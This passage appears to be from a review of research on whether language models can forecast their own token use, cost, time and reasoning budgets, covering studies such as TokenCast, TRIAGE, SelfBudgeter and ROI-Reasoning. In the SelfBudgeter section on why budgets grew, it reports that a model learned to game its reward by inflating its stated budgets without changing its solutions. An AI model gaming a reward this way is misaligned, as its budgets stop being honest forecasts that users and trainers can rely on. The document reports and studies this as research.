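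On 175 requests, GPT-4's estimates of its response length were off by an average of 22 words. But each estimate was already in the text when GPT-4 wrote its response, so the model could fit the response to the estimate. When Zheng and colleagues compared the estimates with responses GPT-4 wrote to the original requests alone, the average error rose to 100 words. For Claude, it rose from 37 to 63. Vicuna-7B, a small open model, was off by about 122 words either way, because its estimates had almost no effect on the length of its responses. GPT-4's 22-word error is therefore due at least as much to fitting the response to the estimate as to predicting the length.

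Zheng and colleagues improved the forecasts by fine-tuning Vicuna-7B on 10,000 requests to output only a number. The target was the length of the longest of four sampled responses. The training cut the model's average error by two-thirds, from 193 to 63.

### Forecasting the cost of a coding task

Chat responses are short and a model writes them in one go, but an agent that fixes a bug has to read files, run tests and often try again. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to forecast how many tokens they would use on such tasks. The models included GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and three versions of Claude Sonnet. Each model worked four times on each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues with tests that check each fix.

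To make a forecast, the same agent could use its usual tools to explore the code, including opening files and running the existing tests, but it had to finish with an estimate instead of a fix. It estimated input tokens, which the model reads, separately from output tokens, which it writes, and divided both among phases such as debugging and verification. The prompt included one worked example, in which the agent looked through a codebase and forecast 1,250,000 input tokens and 18,500 output tokens. Each model made three forecasts per problem.

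The highest correlation between forecast and actual token use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, which means the forecasts accounted for about 15% of the variance. Kimi K2 had the highest correlation for input tokens, at 0.38, while the other models forecast input tokens less well than output tokens. All eight models usually underestimated their token use, especially for input tokens, which ran into the millions.

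To check whether the models gave low estimates because they copied the scale of the worked example, Bai and colleagues removed it and tested the two models that still followed the instructions reliably. Both underestimated by more without it. The correlations for Sonnet 4.5 fell to between 0.12 and 0.14, and those for GPT-5.2 were 0.18 for input and 0.21 for output. The example had therefore been helping, and some of the models' skill in the main results may depend on it.

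The forecasts also used tokens. GPT-5.2's forecasts cost less than 6% as much as the task itself, and Sonnet 4.5's cost 32% as much. Forecasts from Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 cost more than twice as much as the task.

### When a forecast ranks tasks but misses the amount

Because correlation ignores errors of scale, an agent can rank tasks fairly well and still be far out on their cost. Suppose an agent makes these forecasts for five tasks:

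| Task | Forecast (tokens) | Actual (tokens) |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| B | 3,000 | 20,000 |
| C | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| D | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| E | 7,000 | 50,000 |

The correlation is 0.5, higher than any that Bai and colleagues found. But the forecasts miss by an average of 25,000 tokens, while someone who guessed 30,000 for every task would miss by only 12,000. Multiplying every forecast by six corrects the overall bias and reduces the average error to 10,400, slightly better than the constant guess. However, the user needs records of earlier tasks to know that six is the right factor, and those records would also supply the constant guess.

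Forecasts like these can still help identify tasks that are likely to be expensive, and Bai and colleagues suggest using them to warn users before such tasks run. A person's rating of the task may work about as well. SWE-bench Verified includes experts' estimates of how long each fix would take a professional developer. These estimates and the agents' token use had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.32. If both were normally distributed, that would correspond to an ordinary correlation of about 0.5. Token use is far from normally distributed, so the conversion is rough, but it gives no sign that agents who inspect the code forecast better than a coarse human label does.

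### Tokens the model reads

An agent's output includes its reasoning, code and commands, but most of the tokens it is billed for are input, because each call to the model includes the conversation so far. If the agent opens a file of 8,000 tokens and then makes 20 more calls, the file adds 160,000 input tokens. The agent may correctly predict that it will open the file but not know how long the file is, or how much text a failing test will print.

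Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, work out how this cost builds up. They divide a run into segments. A segment with $n$ calls starts with an input of $L$ tokens, adds $g$ tokens to the conversation and uses $C$ tokens in total. If nothing were added and the model wrote nothing, the segment would use $nL$ tokens, so the extra cost is $b = C - nL$. When segment $B$ follows segment $A$, the extra cost of the two together is

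$$b_{A \circ B} = b_A + b_B + n_B\, g_A$$

The last term is the amount of text that $A$ added, multiplied by the number of calls in $B$ that reread it. So if a forecast is wrong about how much text a tool will return early in a run, the resulting error grows with every later call.

How much this affects the bill depends on the provider's prices. Providers charge much less for text they have recently processed and stored, but Bai and colleagues found that rereading stored text was still the largest part of Sonnet 4.5's cost in every phase of the work. Smékal (2026), however, found in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* that Kimi K3's output made up only 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost. A perfect forecast of its own output would have covered about half of Kimi K3's bill.

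### Running the task once

Since an agent's forecast may cost more than the task itself, Smékal tried predicting the task's cost from a trial run. He took five problems from SWE-bench Verified and wrote 12 descriptions of each, ranging from a full specification to raw test output. Kimi K3 attempted the problem from each description 15 times at each of three effort settings, for 2,700 runs in total.

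The predictor first learns from four of the problems how cost varies with the description and the effort setting. It then uses one run on the fifth problem to set the overall level. If $z$ is the logarithm of the trial run's cost, and $\hat{s}$ is the typical log cost of a description and setting relative to the average for its problem, the prediction is

$$\hat{y}_{\text{new}} = z - \hat{s}_{\text{trial}} + \hat{s}_{\text{new}}$$

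For example, if runs on the other four problems cost five times as much at the highest effort as at the lowest, an 11-cent trial at the lowest effort gives a prediction of 55 cents for the highest.

| Trial runs | Cost of trials | Median error | Predictions within 50% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | $0 | 161% | 25% |
| 1 | $0.11 | 36% | 67% |
| 3 | $0.34 | 29% | 74% |
| 10 | $1.13 | 25% | 76% |

With one trial run, the correlation between predicted and actual cost rose from 0.08 to 0.72. Smékal compares this with the 0.04 to 0.39 that Bai and colleagues found for the agents' own forecasts. The comparison favours the trial run because Smékal used only five problems, with median costs ranging from $0.11 to $1.16, so one run is enough to tell a cheap problem from an expensive one. He also didn't ask Kimi K3 for its own forecast, so we don't know how well it would have done on the same problems.

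A trial run is also of little use to someone who needs the task done only once. Kimi K3 solved four of the five problems at least 98% of the time, so the trial will usually have completed the task already. Trial runs are more useful for recurring tasks, or for deciding whether to pay for a higher effort setting.

### Updating the forecast during the run

TokenCast makes a forecast before the task starts and revises it after every call to the model. It uses sets of decision trees trained on records of earlier runs, with inputs such as the length of the last request, the number of items left in the agent's plan and the number of recent calls without progress. It never asks a language model for an estimate. All the forecasts for a run together take about 33 milliseconds.

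Ouyang and colleagues tested it on 240 tasks with six models and compared it with the models' own stated forecasts. The table shows the average error in tokens on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Forecast | Before the task | After each call |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | Stated by the model | 152,000 | 126,000 |
| | TokenCast | 144,000 | 80,000 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Stated by the model | 221,000 | 173,000 |
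| | TokenCast | 192,000 | 124,000 |

Averaged over all the models and kinds of task, TokenCast's forecasts before the task were 2.2% worse than those of the best alternative in each case, but its forecasts after each call were 27.8% better. In one run, the forecast rose when a check failed and fell again after the agent found a workaround.

TokenCast is trained on records of many runs by the same model on similar tasks, which the model itself does not have. When Ouyang and colleagues applied it to an unfamiliar kind of task without retraining, its error after each call was 47% higher than the error of the models' own forecasts. When it had 20 tasks of the new kind to learn from, its error was 15% lower than theirs. A model's own forecast is therefore most useful when there are no records of similar tasks.

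Ouyang and colleagues also asked the models for a range that should contain the true figure 90% of the time. The ranges they gave before the task contained it only 52.7% of the time. TokenCast's ranges contained it 82.0% of the time but were about twice as wide. Later in the run, the models' own ranges contained it 77.0% of the time, so they were still too narrow.

### Estimates in seconds and minutes

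People seldom write about tokens, so a model might be better at predicting how long it will take. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 short tasks, such as debugging or summarising, and then timed the models.

| Model | Median ratio of estimate to actual time | Correlation |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 |
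| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |

GPT-5's estimates were about six times too high, the largest bias of any model, but they also had the highest correlation with the actual times, so GPT-5 ranked tasks better than the others did. The two small models' estimates were closer in size to the actual times but had no significant relationship to them.

Garikaparthi also asked models which of two tasks would take longer. They were almost always right about randomly chosen pairs, whose durations often differed by a factor of two or more. He then selected 11 pairs in which the task labelled as harder had finished sooner, and GPT-5 was right about only two of them. This suggests that it was judging by difficulty, since a forecaster that used only difficulty would get all 11 wrong. But the durations in these pairs could be close. In one pair they were 9.4 and 10.1 seconds, which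 even a good forecaster could easily put in the wrong order.

Estimates were not much more accurate after the task was finished. When asked how long it had taken, GPT-4o answered 42 seconds on average for tasks that had taken 8. Garikaparthi argues that models learn from training text how long tasks take people, but have no access to their own speed or to the time that has passed. The same 200 tokens may take 4 seconds on one machine and 20 on another. Estimates in seconds are therefore wrong both because the model misjudges the amount of work and because it doesn't know how fast the hardware is.

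*AgentTime* (2026) tested newer models on longer work. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 forecast how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks, and then did the tasks in separate runs without a time limit. To see whether the forecasts $\hat{T}$ kept pace with the actual times $T$, the study fitted the line

$$\log \hat{T} = \alpha + \beta \log T$$

With a slope $\beta$ of 1, a task that takes twice as long gets a forecast twice as high, on average.

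| Model | Median actual time | Forecasts that were too high | Average ratio of forecast to actual time | Slope $\beta$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 minutes | 83% | about 3 | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 minutes | 66% | 1.4 | 1.12 |
| Fable 5.1 | 13 minutes | 63% | 1.3 | 0.89 |

These forecasts are much more useful than a constant guess near the average, which would have a slope of zero. GPT-5.6 Sol's bias is also fairly steady, so dividing its forecasts by three would remove most of it. But the slope doesn't measure how far individual forecasts scatter around the line. The times also include waiting for tools as well as reasoning.

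The models in these two studies mostly overestimated their time, whereas the agents that Bai and colleagues tested underestimated their tokens. The models and tasks differ, but the contrast fits Garikaparthi's account. A model that starts from how long a job would take a person will tend to overestimate its own time, but it has no human figure to start from when estimating tokens.

### Is the forecast lost between the hidden state and the answer?

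Linear probes can predict the length of a response from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, and Merzouk and colleagues found that they always beat a constant guess. The probes predicted single responses of a few hundred tokens, while the coding agents, whose results were weak, had to predict entire tasks. The gap between the two results is therefore only weak evidence that models encode a good forecast they can't put into words.

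TokenCast's experiments include a fairer comparison. Qwen3.8-27B is an open model, so Ouyang and colleagues could read its hidden states as well as ask it for forecasts. They used two predictors based on hidden states, one called TRAIL and the entropy-guided one by Xie and colleagues. For a single call, with the request known and nothing yet written, the average errors in tokens were:

| Method | SWE-bench Verified | Search-R1 |
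|---|---:|---:|
| TRAIL | 109.0 | 65.9 |
| Entropy-guided predictor | 102.9 | 71.4 |
| Stated by the model | 105.5 | 76.1 |

In this case, asking the model for a forecast gave most of the information that probes could find in its hidden states. The stated forecasts were about as good as the probes' on the coding tasks and somewhat worse on Search-R1, a set of questions that require several searches. The researchers had to adapt each method to agents, and better probes might widen the gap.

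### Would a token counter help?

A model gets little practice at counting its own tokens. *TASE* (2025) tested whether models could count the units in a text and write a text of a given length. Most models became much less accurate as the length grew, though OpenAI's o3 stayed 80% to 100% accurate up to 250 words or tokens. *Context Language Models* (2026) asked models how many tokens were already in their prompt. For longer prompts, the models tended to repeat a few answers, such as 6,200 or 9,800. Their estimates improved when the prompt included a note giving the token count up to that point, especially when the note was close to the question.

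Models have some idea of how a text's length relates to the time it took to generate, once the text exists. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) asked six models which of two finished responses had taken longer to generate. The models were right 67% to 92% of the time, and 93% to 100% when the prompt included the token counts.

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a running total of their usage, which should fix their forecasts if poor counting were the main problem. It recorded complete runs by five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and replayed each run to the model that produced it, one turn at a time. At each turn, the model saw its total so far and either gave a range for how much more it would need or declared the task impossible.

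The models were still too optimistic. In all 20 combinations of model and task, they underestimated what remained more often than they overestimated it. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.7 solved the most problems (71.9%), but its ranges contained the true figure only 30.3% of the time. GPT-5.2 Instant solved 57.8%, and its ranges contained it 44.3% of the time. In runs that eventually failed, the models still rated the task as possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. With a running total, a model doesn't have to count the tokens it has used, but it still has to estimate how much work is left.

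Training on the outcomes helped more. Lin and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters to forecast its token use on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to their targets. The share of its predicted ranges that contained the true figure rose from 10.5% to 47%. With the same kind of training on Search-R1, the share reached 56.7%, and the midpoint of the range was typically within 9% of the true figure. But trained models kept only 17% to 36% of their score when tested on a different task. They had learned how many tokens a particular kind of task takes rather than a general way to estimate their own token use.

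### Does a model know itself better than another model does?

A stated forecast may draw on information that only the model has, or it may be a general judgement that any capable model could make from the same prompt. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Me, Myself, and π*. In one test, a model had to predict, without reasoning, a specified word, from the first to the tenth, of its own response to a prompt. Other models then made the same predictions about it. Across this and three other tasks, models generally predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (p = 0.021).

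Another of the tasks comes closer to forecasting reasoning. Naphade and colleagues gave models ethical dilemmas with two options and had them reason about each one ten times, which gave a probability $p$ for each choice. They then asked for an immediate choice, which gave probabilities $p^*$, and for an immediate prediction of what the model would choose after reasoning, which gave $p'$. For GPT-5.2, the predictions were closer to the reasoned choices than the immediate choices were:

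$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p') < D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p^*)$$

So GPT-5.2 may have some information about what its reasoning will conclude before it starts. But this measure heavily penalises overconfidence. If the model chooses the first option 70% of the time after reasoning, an immediate answer of 99% has a divergence of 0.78, while an uninformed answer of 50% has a divergence of 0.08. Asking for a prediction could therefore improve the score just by making the model more cautious. None of the tasks involved predicting the length of the reasoning.

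Other studies disagree about how much models know about themselves. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict their own answers and each other's. Each predicted the other's answers as well as the other did. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that, in the tests it examined, a linear probe on the input alone matched the models' reports about themselves. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped to predict its behaviour more than explanations by models from other families. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to reconcile some of these results. A model can predict itself better because it uses the same learned concepts to predict as to answer, without observing its own processing. A very similar model would then do nearly as well.

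Early work by Zheng and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on length. They trained three models to predict the length of Vicuna-7B's responses: Vicuna itself, the older GPT-2, and LLaMA-7B, on which Vicuna is based.

| Model making the prediction | Error, small network reading its hidden states | Error, fine-tuned with a length token |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 | 127 | 92 |
| LLaMA-7B | 127 | 81 |
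| Vicuna-7B | 73 | 84 |

The small network predicted best, by a wide margin, when it used Vicuna's hidden states. After fine-tuning, however, LLaMA-7B predicted the length of Vicuna's responses slightly better than Vicuna did. Vicuna reached its lowest error, 63, when it was trained to state the length on instruction, but Zheng and colleagues didn't try this with the other two models. The results therefore don't clearly show that Vicuna had private knowledge of how long its own responses would be. Answering the question for current reasoning models would require a similar comparison, in which each model predicts its own reasoning length and the others'.

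### How much is due to chance?

An agent's cost varies even when it repeats the same task. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. In Smékal's repeated runs, cost typically varied by a factor of 1.34. If costs are log-normal, about two-thirds of runs would fall within that factor of the typical cost. Changing the task description or its level of detail did not affect this spread.

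This puts a ceiling on any forecast, but a fairly high one. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of 1.34 corresponds to a variance of about 0.09 between runs of the same task. The median costs of Smékal's five problems have a variance of about 0.75. The share of the variance that a perfect forecast could explain is then

$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.09} \approx 0.89$$

which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95. If the problems had been much more alike, with typical costs that varied by a factor of only 1.65, the ceiling would still be about 0.86. The calculation is rough, since it uses five problems and one model, but chance alone is unlikely to hold the agents' forecasts down to 0.39.

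Much of the remaining error may come from facts that the agent can learn only by doing the work, such as whether its first fix passes the tests. Bai and colleagues found that in the more expensive runs, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. An agent that inspects the code beforehand can't tell how often it will return to each file.

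## What happens when a model must set its own budget first?

The coding agents in the previous section could give a bad forecast and still finish their tasks, because the forecast did not limit them. A budget does. If a model sets aside 2,000 tokens for a problem that usually takes it 8,000, it must find a shorter solution or stop without an answer. Researchers have tested how well models set such budgets and have trained models to set budgets they can keep.

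### An exam with half the usual tokens

*TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) gave models exams of about 30 problems. Each exam drew its problems from either AIME, GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench (programming problems), or Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions on many subjects). Each model first attempted every problem once in a separate session, and the researchers recorded whether its answer was right and how many tokens it used. They then showed the model all the problems in an exam together and offered it half the tokens it had used on them.

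The model had to reply with one ordered plan that named the problems it would attempt and allocated tokens to each. It could leave problems out. The tokens it used for planning didn't count, and it got no feedback before committing.

The researchers calculated the model's score from the recorded runs, in two ways, rather than having it carry out the plan. With advisory allocations, each problem uses as many tokens as it did in the recorded run, and the exam ends at the first problem that the remaining tokens can't cover. With binding allocations, each problem uses its whole allocation and earns a point only if the recorded answer was right and the recorded run fits within the allocation.

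The main measure is efficiency:

$$\eta = \frac{V - V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{oracle}} - V_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $V$ is the number of points the plan earns, $V_{\text{random}}$ is the average for attempting the problems in random order, and $V_{\text{oracle}}$ is the most points a plan could earn if it were made using every recorded result and the amount of reasoning each attempt used. An efficiency of 0 means the plan does as well as random order, and 1 means it does as well as the oracle plan.

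Suppose an exam has three problems:

| Problem | Tokens in recorded run | Recorded answer |
|---|---:|---|
| A | 1,000 | Right |
| B | 3,000 | Right |
| C | 4,000 | Wrong |

The total is 8,000 tokens, so the budget is 4,000. A planner with perfect knowledge attempts A and B and earns 2 points. Of the six possible orders, the two that start with C use the whole budget on C and earn nothing, the two that put C second earn 1 point, and the two that put C last earn 2. The average across the orders is 1 point, so the efficiency of any plan here is its points minus 1.

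Suppose a model plans to attempt A with 800 tokens and then B with 2,000. If the allocations are advisory, it earns both points and has an efficiency of 1. If they are binding, neither recorded run fits within its allocation, so the model earns nothing and has an efficiency of −1. It chose the right problems in a sensible order but allocated too few tokens to each.

### When the allocations bind

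Al Nazi and Roy Dipta tested 20 models in 30 configurations, with ten of the models run both with and without extended reasoning. Mean efficiency was 0.10 when allocations were advisory, slightly better than random order, and −0.60 when they were binding. The plans earned about half of the points available to a planner with perfect knowledge when allocations were advisory, but only 12% when they were binding. Efficiency was lower with binding allocations in 118 of 120 comparisons.

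The researchers scored the random orders with recorded costs in both cases, so the random planner never had to choose an allocation. An efficiency of −0.60 therefore does not mean that a random planner would have beaten the models under the same rules.

To see how much of the loss came from the allocations, the researchers changed only how many tokens each problem got, keeping each plan's problems, order and total budget the same. They did this for 1,143 plans, one for each combination of exam and configuration that gave a usable plan.

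| Allocation | Mean efficiency | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---:|---:|
| The model's own, binding | −0.57 | |
| Equal shares of the budget, binding | −0.13 | 57% |
| Recorded cost plus 20%, binding | 0.12 | 89% |
| The model's own, advisory | 0.21 | |

Giving each problem an equal share of the tokens worked much better than using the models' own allocations, even though equal shares require no knowledge of the problems. For 80% of the problems they chose, the models allocated fewer tokens than the recorded run used, typically about a quarter as many. Coding agents' stated forecasts were also too low.

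A shortage of tokens explains little of this. When the researchers offered as many tokens as the recorded runs had used, accurate allocations would have covered every problem, but the plans still missed 82% of the available points when allocations were binding, compared with 29% when they were advisory. Random variation between runs doesn't explain it either. When models solved the same problem again, the standard deviation of their token use was 13% of the mean. If token use is roughly normally distributed, an allocation 20% above the average would cover more than nine runs in ten.

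To test whether the models had wasted their budgets on problems they couldn't solve, the researchers built exams for ten configurations using only problems that each configuration had already solved. Efficiency with binding allocations was still negative in 66 of 71 exams. Given two problems, the models put the one that needed less reasoning first 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is equivalent to a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.23, so the models could only weakly predict which problems would need more reasoning.

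Extended reasoning made the models more accurate but did not consistently improve their plans. It did help them recognise questions that could not be answered from the information given. In the ten models tested both with and without extended reasoning, the plans left out 47% of these questions with it, compared with 26% without it.

### Could the models have kept to their allocations?

One weakness of the test is that it compares the model's allocation with a single recorded run. Suppose a model used 4,000 tokens on a problem when it was free to do so, and then allocates 1,500 to it. If the model could solve the problem in 1,500 tokens, the allocation was good, but it gets no credit under this scoring.

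The wording of the prompt contributes to the overruns. It calls for an "estimate" of the tokens each problem will require and includes no warning that a problem earns nothing if the model goes over. Even a model that predicted its token use very well would go over about half the time if it gave its median estimate with no margin. But the wording can't account for allocations that were too small by a factor of four.

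Al Nazi and Roy Dipta partly addressed the first weakness by having three models again solve the problems each had chosen. The new prompt told each model to stay within its own allocations from the exams that offered the full number of tokens, but the software did not enforce them.

| Model | Runs within the allocation | Accuracy, recorded run | Accuracy, new run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.6% | 14.3% | 16.2% |
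| Kimi K2.5 | 6.0% | 8.4% | 13.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 16.0% | 8.8% | 17.1% |

Most runs exceeded their allocations, so the allocations poorly predicted both the models' usual token use and their use under instruction. Accuracy still rose, with GLM's going from 10% to 61% on AIME. The recorded runs had a limit of 4,096 tokens outside programming, so some of the gain may come from runs that reached an answer before a limit cut them off. For problems that hit that limit, the recorded token count is also lower than a full solution would have required.

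*TRIAGE* therefore gives good evidence that models badly underestimate how long they usually reason. It gives weaker evidence about how many points they would earn if software enforced their allocations and they adapted their reasoning to fit.

### Putting the estimate into the prompt

*Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (2024) introduced TALE, an earlier method that lets the model's estimate influence its reasoning. TALE first asks the model to estimate a token budget for a question, then includes that number in a second prompt that asks for the answer. The paper compares the model to a person who needs time to work out an exact answer but can quickly judge how much effort it will take.

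TALE tries to estimate the budget that saves the most tokens without making the answer worse, which may differ from the length the model would have written on its own. For example, a model that usually writes 600 tokens might do best with a budget of 150, so 150 would be a good estimate even though it doesn't predict the model's usual length. But the method works only if the model responds sensibly to the budget. The paper found that a budget saves tokens and preserves performance only within a reasonable range.

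### Training a model to write its budget first

In *SelfBudgeter*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write a token budget and then a solution in one response, like the budget-first model described earlier. They started from versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

In the first stage, the model learned from 3,630 correct solutions to mathematics problems, each with its true length filled in as the budget. It learned which budgets tend to go with which problems and how solutions tend to continue after a given budget.

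The second stage used reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended on three things. The most important was correctness, since every correct answer received a higher reward than any wrong one. The next was a penalty of 0.4 for setting a budget larger than the number of tokens in the original model's correct solution. This penalty did not apply if the original model had got the problem wrong.

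The last part rewarded precision. Let $b$ be the budget, $\ell$ the actual length and $\alpha$ the tolerance. If $\ell$ is within $\alpha b$ of the budget, a correct answer earns

$$0.5 + 0.25\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi\,|\ell - (1-\alpha)b|}{2\alpha b}\right)$$

and otherwise it earns 0.5. With a budget of 1,000 and a tolerance of 0.2, the rewards before any budget penalty are:

| Length of correct solution | Reward |
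|---:|---:|
| 800 tokens | 1.00 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.75 |
| 1,200 tokens | 0.50 |

The highest reward therefore goes to a correct solution that finishes 20% under budget, and one that uses the exact budget earns less. A correct solution of 799 tokens falls outside the tolerance and earns only 0.5. For wrong answers, the reward ranges from −0.5 to 0 and is highest at 1,200 tokens, to encourage the model to work longer on problems it is failing.

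The training made the smaller model's solutions much shorter. Li and colleagues also trained a version with rewards only for correctness and following the output format, which helps show what the budget rewards added.

| Version (1.5 billion parameters) | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original, accuracy | 73.1% | 74.9% | 22.2% |
| Original, tokens | 2,865 | 5,327 | 14,444 |
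| No budget rewards, accuracy | 84.6% | 76.3% | 20.0% |
| No budget rewards, tokens | 1,258 | 3,123 | 11,095 |
| SelfBudgeter, accuracy | 84.1% | 78.5% | 21.1% |
| SelfBudgeter, tokens | 1,232 | 2,327 | 4,288 |

On GSM8K's easy problems, the budget rewards barely changed accuracy or length. On AIME, they cut the length by a further 61%. The accuracy figures for AIME come from three runs on 30 problems, so the three versions differ by only one or two correct answers out of 90. The 7-billion-parameter version also used about half as many tokens as the original, with slightly higher accuracy on all three sets.

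Much of the reduction in length on easy problems came from cutting filler. Li and colleagues looked at 381 GSM8K questions that the smaller model answered correctly both before and after training, but with a solution at least 30% shorter afterwards. In 96% of these, the model had mainly dropped phrases like "Hmm, okay" and "Let me check". In the other 4%, it used a more efficient method.

A budget is more useful to someone waiting for an answer if the model keeps to it. Li and colleagues measured this in most detail for a version trained on GSM8K solutions in the first stage and with a fixed tolerance of 0.2 in the second. About 96% of its solutions were within 50% of the budget, but only 65% were within 20%. A user who sees a budget of 1,000 tokens could therefore usually expect a solution of between 500 and 1,500 tokens.

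This version solved 63.5% of MATH problems, while a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to harder problems solved 74.2%. But the second version stayed within 50% of its budget on only 78% of MATH problems. Long solutions to hard problems seem harder to fit to a budget.

### Why some budgets grew

With the precision reward, the model could score higher by changing only its budget, not its solution. For a correct solution of $\ell$ tokens, the reward is highest when the budget is $\ell/(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerance. For an 800-token solution, that budget is 1,000 tokens with a tolerance of 0.2 and 1,600 tokens, twice the solution's length, with a tolerance of 0.5.

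When Li and colleagues fixed the tolerance at 0.5, the model learned to match budget and length but then began to inflate its budgets, and its solutions ended up near the bottom of the permitted range. The penalty for large budgets did little to prevent this, because it applied only to budgets above the length of the original model's solution. For example, if the original solution took 3,000 tokens and the new one takes 800, a budget of 1,600 incurs no penalty.

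A tight tolerance made the budget settle quickly on whatever length the model was already writing, which made it harder for the model to learn how many tokens each problem needed. With the tolerance fixed at 0.2, AIME solutions shrank to 1,546 tokens and accuracy fell to 10%.

The final version therefore lowers the tolerance steadily during training, from 6 to 0.1. At first, the reward allows any solution up to seven times as long as its budget. By the end, the best budget for an 800-token solution is about 889 tokens, so inflating the budget gains little.

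### Is the number a forecast or an instruction?

When a solution comes out close to its budget, the model may have predicted its length well, or it may have written the solution to fit the number. A simple formula helps to separate the two. Let $d$ be the length the model would write for a question with no number in front of it, and let $k$ be how strongly it follows the number:

$$\ell = d + k(b - d)$$

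Suppose a model would naturally write 1,000 tokens but sets a budget of 600, and $k$ is the fraction of that gap the budget closes. If $k$ is 0, the model ignores the budget and writes 1,000 tokens. If $k$ is 0.5, it writes 800. If $k$ is 1, it writes exactly 600, so the length matches the budget no matter how badly the model chose it. A match is therefore evidence of foresight only to the extent that setting the budget did not cause the match.

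To measure $k$, we can change the budget while keeping the question the same. Li and colleagues did this by filling in budgets from 50 to 2,000 tokens themselves, using the version with the best adherence. The average length rose steadily with the inserted budget, so the number works at least partly as an instruction. But the slope was only moderate, and the fitted line started higher for MATH than for GSM8K, so the question still influenced the length. These results put $k$ somewhere between 0 and 1.

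When the same model chose its own budgets on MATH-500, each extra token of budget corresponded to about 1.03 extra tokens of solution. The formula predicts this for any value of $k$ if the model picks budgets close to its natural length. The model therefore seems to partly forecast its solution length and partly follow the budget. On GSM8K, the figure was 0.79.

Zheng and colleagues removed the number GPT-4 had predicted, to separate its ability to forecast its response length from the number's effect on that length. Researchers could do the same with SelfBudgeter by deleting the budget before the model starts its solution. If the solution's length still matched the budget, the model's forecast was good.

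If a model always keeps to its budget, the budget accurately predicts how much the model will write, but it may still be the wrong amount for the problem. A model that budgets 600 tokens for a problem that needs 2,000 may write exactly 600 and get the wrong answer. The test of such a budget is whether the model uses tokens where they help. SelfBudgeter's budgets rose steadily from GSM8K through the five levels of MATH to AIME, as they should if the model is allocating tokens sensibly. But the model could produce the same pattern by following a rule of thumb for each kind of problem.

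A stricter test would swap budgets between problems of similar difficulty, which leaves the total unchanged. If accuracy fell, the model must have chosen its budgets to suit individual problems. If accuracy stayed the same, one fixed budget for each level of difficulty would probably work just as well.

### Sharing a budget between problems

SelfBudgeter treats every question separately and always attempts it. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to divide one budget among several problems and to skip some of them. Each test had three math problems, one each from GSM8K, MATH and AIME. The model saw all three at the start but had to answer them in order, and the software stopped it after a total of 1,024 or 512 tokens.

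Before each solution, the model wrote a budget level. Level 0 meant fewer than 256 tokens, Level 1 meant 256 to 512, and Level 2 meant more than 512. Level 3 meant the problem was too hard and the model would skip it. The model first learned these levels from examples labelled with the actual number of tokens. Problems it had failed on every attempt became examples of Level 3. During reinforcement learning afterwards, the model earned a point on a problem only if the answer was right and the stated level matched the tokens used.

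The table shows the average score out of 3 on papers that put the AIME problem first. On these papers, a model can easily use up its budget before it reaches the problems it could solve.

| Version of Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,024 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Original, with levels it predicts first | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Trained on correct answers, no cost levels | 1.19 | 0.68 |
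| ROI-Reasoning | 1.12 | 0.93 |

The second row shows an adaptation of TALE in which the untrained model predicts the three levels, which are then added to its prompt. This barely changed the score at 512 tokens and lowered it at 1,024, so asking a small model for a forecast is not enough to make it ration its tokens.

Most of the improvement came from training the model to answer correctly under a token limit shared across problems, even in a version that never stated a forecast of its token use. At 1,024 tokens, the budget used in training, that version did slightly better than the one that forecast its use in levels. The forecasts helped when the budget was halved to 512 tokens. A model can therefore learn to save tokens for later problems without stating a forecast, but stating one may help it adjust to a tighter limit.

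Raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens did not improve ROI-Reasoning's average score on these papers, which stayed at about 1.13. The model may have learned to write short solutions whatever the budget, or the remaining problems may have been too hard for a model of its size.

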